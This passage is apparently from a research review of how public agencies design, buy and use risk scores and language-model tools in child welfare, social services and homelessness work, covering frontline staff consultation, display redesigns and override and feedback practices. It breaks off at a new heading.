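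Some of the saved time may go to the social workers themselves rather than to clients or the council. Before the pilot, Dumfries and Galloway found that its children's social workers were working nine hours a week more than it paid them for. In the pilot, which involved a different team, staff saved up to nine hours a week on average. If children's social workers saved as much, they could use it all to stop working unpaid evenings, and families would see no more of them than before. That would still be a gain in a profession that struggles to keep staff. The council planned to repeat its study of working time after twelve months of full use, which should show how much of the saving reached children and their families.

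## Why developers left out the conditions of use

Most of the British social workers whom Wassall and colleagues interviewed blamed past failures of technology on developers who had not involved practitioners. In other cases, developers may know how staff work but lack the data, money or authority to design for it, or they may understand the work well and set out to change it. Interviews with developers and managers contain examples of all three explanations.

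### What modellers knew about frontline staff

In late 2016 Veale and colleagues interviewed 27 people who built, managed or bought machine learning systems for public bodies. The interviewees worked in five countries, not including the United States, in fields such as tax, policing, justice and child protection. The researchers took notes instead of recording, because public bodies often forbid recording and it can make people less frank.

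Many of the interviewees had thought hard about the staff who would use their models. A modeller in a justice ministry, whose software helped allocate prison courses, knew that staff might use a prediction only when it matched their intuition. The head of a predictive policing project in a large city expected officers to resent orders from "propellorheads and academics", so the project head designed the screen to show several high-risk places that officers could choose from. Two tax agencies could have built more complex models but often chose simpler ones that they could explain to colleagues.

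The interviewees also knew that staff in different jobs could react differently to similar software. A former head of a national policing programme said that helicopter pilots were reluctant to let a computer tell them where to fly. Motorcycle police, who received a list of places where they would probably find offenders, said this was the work they had joined to do.

Some agencies had ways of adding case context. In one country, intelligence officers reviewed maps of predicted burglaries and pointed out, for example, that the local government had just changed the locks in a building. A police modeller described a model that lacked such checks. Officers had investigated car washes for human trafficking after a tip-off, so the model, trained on their reports, predicted trafficking only at car washes.

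Academic researchers were meanwhile developing methods to remove bias from models or explain their results. Veale and colleagues found that these methods often depended on conditions that did not exist in the agencies. Some required data on sensitive characteristics, such as ethnicity, that an agency might not hold. Most relied on the patterns in the data staying the same, but when one police force sent patrols to the predicted places, crime moved and the model's accuracy fell sharply within four weeks.

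The agencies dealt with such problems mainly through meetings, manual checks and informal rules, which do not come with the software when another agency adopts it. One police modeller said that other districts had to work out for themselves how to turn the maps into patrols, and sometimes had somebody without the right skills check the maps. A tax official worried that a poorer European country was being offered models trained elsewhere, although it seemed unwilling to pay for staff who could adapt them. Staff in the next agency may therefore receive only the model, even if the tool's first developers considered carefully how people would use it.

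Veale and colleagues warned other researchers not to assume that the people who buy and run these systems are naive. Their interviews support the warning, but the people who agreed to talk were probably more thoughtful than average, and the researchers did not ask frontline staff whether the safeguards worked. The interviewees were also mainly concerned with whether staff would trust and use a prediction, rather than how much extra work it would give them.

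### Targets chosen from available records

Agencies keep records to run their services, so models often predict a recorded event that only roughly matches the one that matters. The justice ministry's modeller told Veale and colleagues that the ministry wanted to predict offending but had to use convictions. Using convictions could make groups that the police and courts treated more harshly look more dangerous.

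*Exploring Public Sector Managers' Motivations in Deploying Decision Support Tools* (McIntyre, 2019) describes a similar problem in New Zealand. It draws on 17 interviews with 13 senior managers, mostly at the Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits and helps people find work. From 2017 the ministry used software to place clients in one of five streams, which offered different amounts of a case manager's time. The software normally ranked clients by how much similar clients had benefited from each stream. One intensive service had too little data for this, so the software ranked clients for it by their predicted future cost to the benefits system.

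Almost all the managers said that they cared about clients' well-being and had used cost because the ministry recorded it consistently. One said, "It was never about spend". McIntyre suggests that the ministry may have come to regard lower cost as good in itself, or that managers were stuck with data systems designed under earlier reforms to track spending. Both may be true. The policy began under a government that wanted to reduce the future welfare bill, so politicians had asked about cost, which was also the easiest figure to obtain.

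### Who can stop a tool

In *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) examined how agencies decide whether to build or buy a tool. They identified 19 American agencies that had used or considered AI, and three agreed to take part. The 16 participants were six agency leaders, six developers and researchers, two frontline managers and two frontline workers. Each 90-minute session included an exercise in which participants listed what agencies should consider before adopting a tool.

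People within the agencies disagreed, and some people's objections counted for much more than others'. One agency built a tool to score reports of child maltreatment. The agency's director, who had once been a teenage parent from a minority group and had dealt with child services, doubted that the score would have helped, and the agency never used the tool. The manager of the development team still thought the director was mistaken, because the model would probably have rated the director's family as very low risk.

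When frontline workers objected, leaders and developers mostly tried to convince them, attributing the objections to fear of losing jobs, ideas picked up from the media or a poor understanding of data. Workers who had tried the tools gave other reasons. One worker was tired of hearing that staff only had to "push a button", because somebody had to enter the data consistently and each agency recorded different things. The worker compared the accumulating small tasks to "death by a 1,000 cuts".

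In one agency, a researcher told developers before launch that a new tool would create this extra work. Somebody suggested software that would fill in the fields automatically, but the development team could not build it because another group controlled the data-entry system.

Managers also chose goals that suited the agency. One researcher had repeatedly told colleagues that their tools served targets such as federal performance measures, not the people the agency was supposed to help, and said the colleagues were tired of hearing it. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that managers and frontline workers can also disagree about what is relevant to a task.

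Courts added another pressure that developers did not control. One frontline worker tried out a tool that estimated whether children in care could safely go home, and feared that a parent's lawyer would use a favourable score against the agency even when the parent was still taking drugs. Some lawyers advised agencies against building such tools because the scores could become evidence in a lawsuit. One leader avoided the lawyers because they considered only the risks. This may have sped up development, but it excluded people who could have explained how others would use the score.

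The study is strongest on what leaders and developers think. The agencies chose the participants, and the two frontline workers came from an agency that had involved them in testing. Staff who weren't consulted may have had more complaints.

### Consultation after the main decisions

These agencies consulted frontline staff, but usually late. Developers asked frontline managers whether the most heavily weighted items in a model made sense, and asked workers to try the finished version. One worker said that colleagues had run the tool without assessing it. They may have been short of time, afraid of offending the developers or unsure what the developers wanted to know. The developers could easily have taken the lack of feedback for approval.

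Workers wanted a say in what the model predicted and whether they could override its result. By the pilot stage, developers had already chosen what to predict, and managers had often decided whether workers could go against it. Frontline managers got involved somewhat earlier, but one worker thought such managers forgot what the daily work was like.

Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, report that Allegheny County also collected call screeners' views only after the developers had built the model, through surveys that mainly checked whether the screeners understood the training. The county later added the type of allegation to the model's inputs at the screeners' request, but did not change what the model predicts.

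Consulting workers earlier does not guarantee them more influence. Poland's labour ministry did not let the job centre staff it consulted decide the size of each profile, and nobody built the tools that Danish caseworkers described.

Consulting families is harder still. *Studying Up Public Sector AI* describes one agency that built its own tools and had an outside committee comment on ethical questions. The committee included parent advocates and people who had been in foster care. Developers at another agency wanted something similar, but they had not been given a budget for it and did not know whom to approach. They were still discussing whether they could pay people and hold meetings outside office hours.

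### Buying a tool before anyone can try it

Purchasing rules create a further difficulty for agencies that buy software. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees involved in technology purchases in seven American cities. Five of the cities could not build their own AI and bought it under rules designed for all purchases, including pencils and school buses.

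In a full competition, the city publishes a description of what it needs and suppliers send proposals. In one city, about ten employees scored each proposal on criteria such as the project plan and the supplier's team, then invited the top three suppliers to give demonstrations. The city then negotiated a contract. It could use the software only after signing, when the contract had already fixed the price and the support the supplier owed. One city that was struggling to reach a supplier discovered that its contract allowed only five phone calls for support. Several employees regretted terms they had accepted before problems appeared.

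This sequence makes it particularly hard to learn the conditions in which staff will use a tool. A supplier can demonstrate an override button in a meeting, but the demonstration will not show whether a supervisor who must make a decision every six minutes has time to use it. Cities' technical reviews considered usability, along with security and compatibility with existing systems. But the reviewers were mostly technology staff, and the researchers did not interview the frontline employees who would use the products.

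Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that the problem begins with the tender, the document in which an agency sets out what it wants from suppliers. Tenders rarely specify how staff should be able to question, correct or override a system, so suppliers decide. A control may then be "technically present but practically unusable", for example because staff have too little time to use it. The argument is plausible, but it is based on a review of earlier literature, not on actual tenders.

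A detailed specification can also leave out the conditions of use. The government's requirements for the Integrated Children's System included the seven-day deadline, so a supplier could not have removed it even after watching English social workers deal with full inboxes.

Formal purchasing rules only partly explain why the conditions of use were left out, because most of the AI in the seven cities arrived by other routes. Employees could buy cheap products with a government payment card, accept free ones or join another government's contract, often without any review. Participants in *Studying Up Public Sector AI* said that suppliers sometimes added AI features to existing software through updates without telling the city.

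Workers now also choose tools themselves. Esnaashari and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini dominate AI use in the public sector, largely because individuals have adopted them. In 17 interviews in Britain for *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) heard that council staff were using ChatGPT secretly, sometimes with confidential case notes. Managers did not impose the chatbot on these workers, but its developers did not design it for a children's services office, and a worker who uses it secretly cannot ask the council to check its answers or adapt council procedures.

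### What suppliers gain

Veale and colleagues noticed that contractors tended to judge a model by whether the client bought it, while modellers inside an agency judged it by whether their department used it. In-house modellers therefore have more reason to find out why staff ignore a prediction than contractors, who may already have been paid.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined what suppliers tell public buyers. A coalition of American state and local governments had written 23 questions for suppliers to answer about each product, on topics such as training data and performance. The researchers read 39 completed questionnaires and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

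Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 questionnaires received the top score for this. But 21 gave no performance results, and most of these mentioned a performance measure without giving a figure. One supplier, asked about performance, reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90%. Because the coalition published the answers, small firms regarded them as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw its entry.

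Buyers encourage this. One city finance specialist did not care how a product worked, only how it solved the problem. The figures show that a company can sell to governments without publishing evidence of how well its product works or how much checking it requires from staff. They do not show how suppliers of risk scores behave, because many of the products had nothing to do with decisions about people's cases.

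Councils in England have little power over their suppliers. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described very few specialist suppliers, and one said that councils were "sort of at the mercy of vendors", who might not act on feedback in time. American city employees told Johnson and colleagues that some suppliers refused to share accuracy figures for different groups of people. But one employee, whose city required an AI review, turned down a product after its supplier called basic performance information proprietary. Another supplier openly described the conditions in which its drones were inaccurate, and Beam adapted its note-taking software to examples from Dumfries and Galloway.

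Commercial motives cannot explain every case. University researchers led the design of the Allegheny tool, and the Polish labour ministry wrote its own formula. Staff still complained that both tools missed important facts.

### Whose expertise counts

Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues offer a broader explanation, which they call an AI failure loop. They argue that managers and developers underrate work that women mostly do, such as social work, teaching and home care. About 85% of American social workers are women. Because outsiders misunderstand what these workers know, they overestimate how much of the work software can do and leave the workers out of the design. They then evaluate the tool by measures that favour it and blame the staff when it disappoints. This makes the workers look less competent, so the outsiders start the next project with an even lower opinion of them.

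Their best evidence is a comparison with doctors. Hospitals spent decades and millions of dollars on decision tools that doctors ignored, so researchers began studying what doctors needed. Judges, too, can disregard a risk score without fearing for their jobs. Allegheny's call screeners did not have that freedom. Home health aides, who help elderly and disabled people with tasks such as washing and cooking, received even less attention. A 2022 review found only nine studies of technology meant to support them, and in seven of these the technology was also meant for other groups.

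The comparison suggests that developers listen to people who can refuse to use their products. It is weaker evidence that gender or low status is the cause, because doctors and judges also have legal responsibilities and professional independence that call screeners lack. Software that told police helicopter pilots where to fly annoyed them too, although they are not a low-status or mostly female workforce. Frontline workers are not always powerless, since Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues note that some social service agencies have withdrawn tools after their staff protested.

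The argument also depends heavily on evidence already described. Anna Kawakami led the 2022 study of Allegheny's call screeners and the 2024 interview study with agency leaders, and the 2025 paper uses both in its account of social work. Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University co-wrote the 2024 study and the two American studies of purchasing. This group has had unusual access to public agencies, but its papers do not independently confirm one another.

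### Ignorance, constraint and choice

The criticism that developers ignored the context is most justified where leaders dismissed complaints about data entry as a fear of technology. It is unfair to the team that wanted to fill in the fields automatically but did not control the system.

Some developers understood frontline habits well and designed their tools to counteract them. Allegheny's designers chose the two-year prediction for this reason, and the county withheld details of the model partly to stop staff adjusting their entries. Similarly, a tax official told Veale and colleagues that the agency informed its auditors what a model was meant to detect but not which indicators it used, because they might investigate based on the indicators instead of the model's results.

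Workers may find it hard to tell such a decision from ignorance, since either way the tool disregards something they consider important. The decision may still be right. In the Colorado trial, where teams saw a similar two-year score, children seem to have suffered fewer injuries. But developers who deliberately disagree with frontline staff can explain their reasons, and Allegheny's call screeners were still unsure years later how a risk two years away should affect today's decision.

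New Zealand offers the clearest evidence that managers don't always want software to control their staff. The managers McIntyre interviewed said they wanted to support case managers' discretion and save them time. One of their tools, on trial from July 2018, compared a client's existing record with the rules of local services and listed the services the client could use. Case managers had no extra typing to do and chose from the list with the client. British social workers asked for much the same thing five years later.

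The software that sorted clients into streams fits the managers' account less well. It made the first decision about each client, because the ministry had about 250,000 clients and managers thought nobody could sort them by hand. Case managers could still recommend a different stream for later appointments. The managers said they did not intend to use the data to monitor individual employees. McIntyre compared the managers' accounts with official documents and press reports, but did not report any interviews with case managers, who would know how free they felt to disagree with the software. In Allegheny, the county and some of its staff had given different accounts of that freedom.

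## Redesigning the screen and the model

Several research teams have redesigned part of a tool in response to frontline workers' complaints. Most changed the screen, which is the easiest part to change. Some also asked which facts the model should use and what it should predict. Workers have tried only a few of these designs on real cases.

### Ten ideas for Allegheny's screen

The researchers who watched Allegheny's call screeners also asked them how the tool should change. For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues prepared ten ideas, some of which came from the workers, and sketched seven. They discussed the ideas with 12 call screeners and supervisors, but the interviews took place during working hours and not everyone saw every idea.

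| Idea | Workers who expected it to help |
|---|---|
| Let the worker add or remove people and facts, then recalculate the score | 8 of 8 |
| Point out facts the worker may have missed | 6 of 7 |
| List the main facts behind the score beside facts the model cannot know | 6 of 8 |
| Show what happened in similar past cases | 6 of 9 |
| Tell workers privately how their own past cases turned out | 4 of 6 |

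The paper's title quotes a supervisor who rejected the fourth idea: "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." Others feared that staff who saw what had happened to similar families would expect the same for this one. Two-thirds of those who discussed the idea still saw some use in it, such as backing up a recommendation. The supervisor's objection also applies to any statistical risk score, which compares a family with similar ones in old records but doesn't show the comparison as the sketch did.

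Workers also saw little use in a curve showing the range of scores a family might plausibly have received. Some said they would ignore the range and just look at the peak, and one expected to be "even more confused". They preferred a warning that gave a concrete reason for doubt, such as a report that named no abuser. One call screener remembered a child with serious behavioural diagnoses who had scored low because the child's services were in another county and the model had no record of them.

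Workers had reservations about even the popular ideas. If a screen showed that a report was the fourth about a mother, one call screener would still want to read the reports, since all four might concern the same incident. One worker liked the idea of private feedback so much that they wanted a contest for best worker, but two others feared that managers would use the feedback against them, although the researchers had asked everyone to imagine that nobody else would see it.

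### Sibyl and the reasons behind a score

Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) went further in *Sibyl* and built working displays. They spent a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado, the site of the randomised trial. The county's teams took five to ten minutes over each report. They spent most of this time going through the details, and much of it weighing what put the child at risk against what protected them.

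The researchers first gave three teams old reports with a risk score attached. The teams tended to disregard scores that contradicted their own view, and one said, "Wish we knew how we got to the score." The researchers then designed five displays:

- the facts that raised or lowered this child's score
- a "sandbox" for changing facts to see how the score would move
- the histories of similar children
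- the facts that matter most to the model in general
- the typical facts, and the rate of removal from home, among past children with the same score

The first display uses a method called SHAP. It takes the difference between the prediction for this child and the average prediction, and divides it among the facts in the child's record. Red bars show the facts that raise the score, and blue bars show the facts that lower it.

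Screeners objected to the display of similar histories, much as the Allegheny supervisor had, and the researchers left it out of the formal test. Thirteen screeners and 12 data or social scientists with no screening experience then tried the other four displays. Each participant saw up to seven reports, decided whether to investigate each one and noted which displays had helped.

| Display | Helpful to screeners | Helpful to non-screeners |
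|---|---|---|
| Facts behind this score | 91.8% of cases | 90.7% of cases |
| Sandbox | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Past children with the same score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Facts that matter most in general | 0% | 0% |

The screeners' comments led to seemingly minor changes that made the list much easier to read. The first version listed all of the model's more than 400 inputs, including those with no effect. The revised version shows ten unless the worker asks for more. It replaces "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings" and combines several overlapping entries for age into one. Some oddities came from the model, not the wording. One participant noticed that two parents' missing dates of birth counted strongly in the family's favour and could not imagine why that would protect a child.

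The study shows that screeners want reasons, but not that reasons improve their decisions. The family records were artificial, so there were no real outcomes to check, and the participants themselves judged what was helpful. Screeners' most common explanation for trusting a score was that it matched what they already thought. Kawakami's team cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept a computer's mistakes. In the Sibyl study, non-screeners said they had relied heavily on the model in 46.4% of cases, and screeners in 15.6%. A newly hired screener might behave more like the non-screeners.

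The sandbox did badly in Colorado, although all eight Allegheny workers liked a similar idea. Differences between the two tests could explain this. Allegheny's staff imagined correcting the scores of families they knew about and passing the new score to a supervisor. The Colorado screeners had artificial records, so they had no private knowledge to add, and their changes affected nothing. They also worked under time pressure, and thought the sandbox might suit supervisors reviewing past decisions.

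### An illustrative score of 13

The family, scores and times in this example are invented. A neighbour reports that a six-year-old is often home alone after school. The software gives the family a score of 13 out of 20, which triggers no default decision. The table adds one piece of information at a time.

| The screen shows | What the worker learns | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The risk is middling | 2 seconds |
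| The ten main facts | Four earlier reports and an adult's time in jail raised the score, and the lack of any earlier removal lowered it | 20 seconds |
| The person each fact concerns | Three of the reports and the jail record concern the mother's former partner | 10 seconds |
| The score without the former partner | 8 | 30 seconds |

The number alone is quick to read but gives the worker almost nothing to act on. A worker who knows that the scale has twenty equal bands can work out that about 60% of children score lower, but that is not enough to decide whether to send an investigator.

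The ten facts give the worker something to check. Ten short lines are about 80 words, which take 20 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. But an Allegheny call screener will already have read most of the facts in the data warehouse, and one screener asked to see only the unusual facts that had pushed a score up. Two or three such lines would take about five seconds to read.

The names make the score specific enough to question. The worker now knows to ask whether the former partner still sees the child, and can phone the neighbour or the school to find out. The call would take far longer than reading the screen, but it might be the display's most useful result.

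The last step shows how much of the score depends on this man, but not whether he has gone. If he still collects the child from school, 13 is the better figure. The drop to 8 also does not mean that the child would become safer if he left, because the model has learned which records tend to precede a removal, not what causes one. Sibyl's screeners worried that colleagues would misread the sandbox in this way.

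The four steps together take about a minute. Allegheny's supervisors have about six minutes for each decision, so the full display would take a sixth of their time. For the Colorado teams, which decided after one or two minutes of discussion, a minute is a lot. An agency could reasonably show everybody the score and the unusual facts, and keep the rest for middling scores or cases where the worker disagrees with the score.

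### Letting workers correct the score

Allegheny's staff wanted the recalculated score to count. The county's rules made them include some relatives who had died or had no part in the child's life, and they believed this distorted the result. One supervisor asked how to weigh a father's jail term ten years ago against his now being a "productive citizen".

Two call screeners wondered at first whether they knew enough to change a score and whether their changes might be biased. They suggested showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score, and a supervisor proposed a box where the worker must explain the change. The British proposal to let social workers enter a budget first and then justify it would similarly let workers set the number as long as they explain it.

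Kawakami and colleagues regard the technical side as a substantial and unsolved problem. Allegheny's designers tested their model on unedited records, so nobody knows how well scores based on edited records predict outcomes. Editing could also make scores less consistent, and consistency was one of the county's reasons for buying a tool. If one screener removes the former partner and a colleague leaves him in, the same report could score 8 with the first and 13 with the second.

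A narrower version would avoid some of this. Workers could mark a person as dead or out of contact, and the software could list these corrections for the county to check. The county could also decide once, for every family, how much a ten-year-old jail term should count. Other case context, such as a relative's worrying behaviour on a recent visit, has no entry to correct, so the worker still needs the authority to set the score aside.

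### Choosing a target that matches the decision

A better screen does not close the gap between what the model predicts and what staff have to decide. All five Allegheny workers whom researchers asked about this agreed that the tool assessed a different kind of risk than they did. One added that a parent's use of mental health services might be a good sign if the parent was keeping up with treatment.

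The Sibyl team considered whether the prediction target might be unhelpful in Colorado and decided it was not, because the developers had built the model to provide relevant information. This reasoning relies on the developers' intentions, and Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the model's development, co-wrote the paper. But the teams had told the researchers that they did not understand the score well enough to use it accurately.

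Every alternative target has problems. An Allegheny supervisor suggested judging decisions only by what happens within 90 days, since later events, such as a single mother's death, may be unrelated to the original report. But a model that predicted new reports within 90 days would still count retaliation reports. Injuries that investigators find are more closely related to the decision, but the agency learns of them only in families it investigates. Hospital records cover everyone but would miss much neglect.

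A successful investigation can also look unnecessary in the data. If an investigator arranges childcare and the six-year-old is no longer left alone, no removal follows. One Allegheny call screener objected to measuring decisions by removals because investigations are usually meant to prevent them.

The Colorado trial gives an agency some reason to keep the mismatch, and Kawakami and colleagues accept that an agency may want a score to change how staff think. They argue that such an agency should work out with its staff which decisions need to improve and how the score will help.

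An agency can also give the prediction to someone other than the call screener. The *Risk Stratification Methodology Report* (2022), from Los Angeles County's child welfare department (DCFS), describes a risk model and applications for supervisors of open investigations. These supervisors have to divide their attention among many families, and a ranking is better suited to that than to a yes-or-no decision about one phone call.

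### Language models and casenotes

Much of the context that scores leave out is in caseworkers' notes, which language models can now read. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* reports an experiment at a large Canadian child welfare agency that was concerned that families' cases were staying open too long. Researchers and agency staff took notes from 100 cases and asked a model whether each one showed progress on an activity in the family's plan, such as a parent learning to control his anger. They used Llama 3.1, which is small enough to run on local computers, so the notes did not have to go to an outside company.

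One researcher also read all 6,031 notes, consulting two colleagues from the agency about the unclear ones. The model's results matched the researcher's on 80% of notes in cases that lasted less than five months, but on only 73% in cases that lasted more than about eight months. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the score was 0.60 in the shortest cases, 0.40 in those lasting about eight to thirteen months, and 0.47 in the longest.

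Most of the errors were false signs of progress. In the eight-to-thirteen-month cases, the model found progress in 47% of the notes where the reader found none. It counted almost any mention of support as progress on a goal to strengthen a family's "support system". It also could not tell which parent had done something, because the researchers had removed names for privacy. It missed other notes because it did not recognise a hospital's initials.

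Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a current model would probably avoid many of these mistakes. Other cases were unclear to people too. One plan called for the agency to get separated parents working with a mediator, but the caseworker had reluctantly ended up mediating between them. Agency staff saw reasons both for and against counting this as progress. In the longest cases, the plan was often out of date. A parent who was supposed to be improving communication with a child might by then be under house arrest. The model did worst on these complicated cases, which were the ones staff most wanted help with.

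The agency's staff suggested a more modest use, in which software could prompt the caseworker to look at the plan again if the notes depart from it. An occasional false alarm would take a few minutes of the worker's time, whereas a false report of progress might lead a manager to close a case too soon.

### A prototype that practitioners helped to design

Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Social Service with AI*, first held workshops to ask 27 staff of two social service agencies in a Southeast Asian country what they wanted. The staff complained of writing up the same material in one format after another. The researchers then built a simple tool on OpenAI's GPT-4. A worker pastes in rough notes and chooses an output, such as a report in a standard format, a list of risks or a plan based on a particular type of therapy.

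Another 24 practitioners tried the tool on anonymised files from their own recent cases, in eight group sessions of 45 to 60 minutes. They liked the reports best, and several said they could copy and paste them. Junior staff found ideas for cases where they were stuck. Supervisors thought the suggestions would give them questions to ask in their regular meetings with junior colleagues about cases.

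The tool was weaker on the matters these workers considered most important. In a family conflict case, it left out the danger of violence, and the worker asked, "Where is the violence?" It proposed a family workshop for a client who did not want outside help, and a talking therapy for another who, in the worker's judgement, lacked the intellectual capacity for it. The practitioners caught these errors because they knew the clients. Some senior staff doubted that a junior colleague would always catch such errors, while others thought a bad plan would soon fail when presented to the client.

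Tan and colleagues conclude that such a tool can be useful without being perfect. That is convincing for reports, which the worker can compare with the notes, but less so for lists of risks, because a missing item leaves nothing on the page to correct. One junior worker also liked being able to move a case forward without consulting a supervisor, who would be the person most likely to notice a missing risk.

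*MedSWFlow* (2026) describes a more structured design for social workers in health care. It splits the drafting of a case plan into six stages, from assessing the case to planning how to evaluate the results, with one stage for anticipating risks. This could make a draft less likely to omit violence, although the model may still fill in the risk section incorrectly. The developers intend the workflow to support professional judgement and supervision, not replace them.

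### Which designs reached daily use

The clearest example of regular use is a screen that shows no score. For *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services*, Masrani, Messier and colleagues (2025) worked for 18 months with staff at the largest emergency shelter in Calgary, Canada. The shelter sometimes bars people who have endangered others, and being barred in winter can put a person's life at risk. Each week, a committee reviews the most serious bars, typically for 20 to 40 people. Its members had to search 23 pages of the shelter's database for information about each person.

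The researchers expected the committee to want counts, charts or summaries. Staff mostly resisted these and asked for the full written log, because the details affected their decisions. The finished tool has one page listing the people under review and another showing a person's logs, bars, housing status and visits to the shelter. The researchers then stayed away for about eight months so that staff could use it without feeling watched. When they returned, the committee was still using it.

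The committee has time to read whole logs because its meetings last two hours or more, but a hotline supervisor does not. The researchers relied on interviews, workshops and observation, so they can show that staff kept using the screen but not that the committee treated barred people more fairly.

Sibyl's status is less clear. *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls the child welfare project a real-world deployment but does not say how many screeners used the displays or for how long. *Pyreal* (2023), which describes the software that puts the explanations into plain language, also lists child welfare screening among the software's real-world applications. The Sibyl researchers had learned that screeners had little time to test designs and could sometimes do so only outside working hours. They had also learned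 that a laboratory study could not reproduce the complexity of screeners' decisions. They now recommend measuring a display's effects while people use it in their ordinary work.

The other designs stayed in research. Kawakami and colleagues did not build working versions of their sketches, the Canadian team did not intend its experiment as a finished product, and practitioners used Tan's prototype only in the test sessions. The Calgary project had advantages that these lacked. The shelter had invited the researchers to build the tool, its own IT team had created the underlying database, and the committee already held a weekly meeting where it could use the tool.

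## Redesigning the organisation around the tool

The Calgary committee kept using its new screen partly because it already had a weekly meeting with enough time to read. Most frontline staff have no such meeting, so workers and researchers have also proposed changes to training, overrides, feedback, performance measures, staffing and how teams make decisions. Agencies have tried only some of these changes, usually without measuring the results.

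### Ignoring, deferring and combining

Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 children's services practitioners at four sites for about an hour each. Their agencies had three tools between them, one in the United States and two in Britain. One tool followed fixed rules and the other two had learned from data. Snow also asked the practitioners what they would do in three invented cases.

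Nine of the 13 people combined the tool's result with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Five ignored it, and one sometimes deferred to it. Two people are counted in two groups. One practitioner who combined the two said that a score of 20 on a case the team had planned to close prompted a second look, but did not always change the decision. Snow linked five conditions to the way people used the tools.

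| Condition | Staff who combined | Staff who ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the tool | Could name many of its data sources and what it predicted | Knew little about its data or workings |
| View of human judgement | Accepted that people miss things and have biases | Thought judgement in person was superior |
| Value of the tool | Thought it helped them work faster or miss less | Doubted that anyone would miss it |
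| Chance to change it | Some had suggested improvements | Felt that complaints led nowhere |
| Match with expectations | Found that it mostly confirmed their views | Had seen scores that made no sense to them |

An agency should not aim for the last condition, since a tool that always agrees with its users adds nothing. The other conditions may be results as well as causes, because someone who finds a score useful has more reason to learn how it works.

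The numbers are also less certain than they look, because staff at two of the sites had not yet started using the tool in their everyday work, and the tools' designers arranged the interviews. People also misjudge their own habits. The practitioner who deferred had said that the tool's warning flags would not guide a decision. But when Snow described a child with five flags whom the practitioner knew and had no worries about, the practitioner's answer was to investigate at once. Snow suspects the reason was fear of missing abuse more than faith in the software.

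Keeping a person involved does not by itself make a decision fairer. Seven of the nine people who combined the tool with their judgement also showed signs of bias. In one invented case, a boy had a low risk rating and poor school attendance, and several said they would treat him more cautiously if a colleague had wrongly closed a similar case the week before.

Gibbs and colleagues used documents, interviews and focus groups to study two American counties that were introducing screening tools. Staff's views of the tools' usefulness depended on how complex the software was and on four factors outside it: how the agency introduced the tools, the surrounding policies, communication within the agency and each person's role. Farley and colleagues, who seem to report on the same study, found that supervisors in particular valued the score.

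### Training on what the model uses

Some of Snow's interviewees dismissed the tools because they believed software could not take account of case notes, although both of the tools that had learned from data did. Allegheny's call screeners had similar gaps in their knowledge of their tool and filled them by guessing.

An agency could correct such mistakes in a session of about two hours. New staff would guess the scores of several old cases, see which records had produced them and discuss what the model could not know. The agency would hold a shorter session whenever it changed the model, because some staff in Allegheny did not learn of changes they had asked for.

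Training hours cost little, but better-informed staff may adjust their entries to get the score they want, which is why Allegheny County withheld details about its tool. Training may also be ineffective. Snow met people who understood the same tool very differently despite having received the same training, and could not explain why. Allegheny County planned a training module in 2024 but does not appear to have reported any results.

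### Cheaper overrides and answered feedback

Allegheny could let supervisors pick the reason for each override from a short list instead of writing it out. The choices might include an out-of-date record, a relative with no contact with the child, or new information from the caller, and staff could still add a comment. Writing the roughly 1,100 reasons a year estimated earlier would take about 92 hours at five minutes each, while picking them from a list would take about six hours at 20 seconds each.

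That would save the whole office less than two hours a week, so the lost time alone can hardly explain the supervisors' resentment. They objected more to writing reasons that nobody seemed to use. The list would help with this too, because managers could count the answers, and developers would know what to fix if, for example, 200 overrides a year concerned absent relatives.

The drawback is that staff may click the first reason without thinking. But Colorado's teams did not have to write reasons, and they still seem to have benefited from the score.

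Managers can also discourage staff from using an override, even when it is easy to use. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, interviewed county staff who use a tool that ranks homeless people for housing. Staff who disagree with a score can run a questionnaire that produces another score. "We're really not supposed to do that", one worker said. The tool had given 3 out of 10 to a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years, and the same worker had struggled to get him help.

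Two of Snow's interviews suggest that responding to feedback can keep workers using a tool. Both practitioners used the same rule-based tool, whose data were often out of date. One had visited a school to discuss a child the tool had flagged, and learned that the child had died. This practitioner complained repeatedly about the data, saw no change and stopped paying attention to the tool. The agency invited the other to join a pilot to make the data more current. That practitioner kept using the tool, and gave partner organisations the names of priority children two weeks before meetings so that they could update the information.

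An agency could make one person responsible for answering every comment within two weeks. In each reply, that person would explain whether the agency had corrected the record, would change the model or disagreed with the comment, and why. If all 1,100 overrides came with a comment that took 15 minutes to answer, the work would take 275 hours, about a sixth of a full-time post.

Replies can make matters worse if they only defend the score, as some Allegheny staff felt they did, so the person who answers needs the power to get a mistake fixed. Agencies can also lose a feedback channel they already had. Before the housing tool, service providers could discuss at least once a year whether the county's questionnaire had the right questions. Those discussions stopped when the model replaced the questionnaire, and some county staff doubted that people without AI expertise could say anything useful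 about the model.

### Performance measures that allow disagreement

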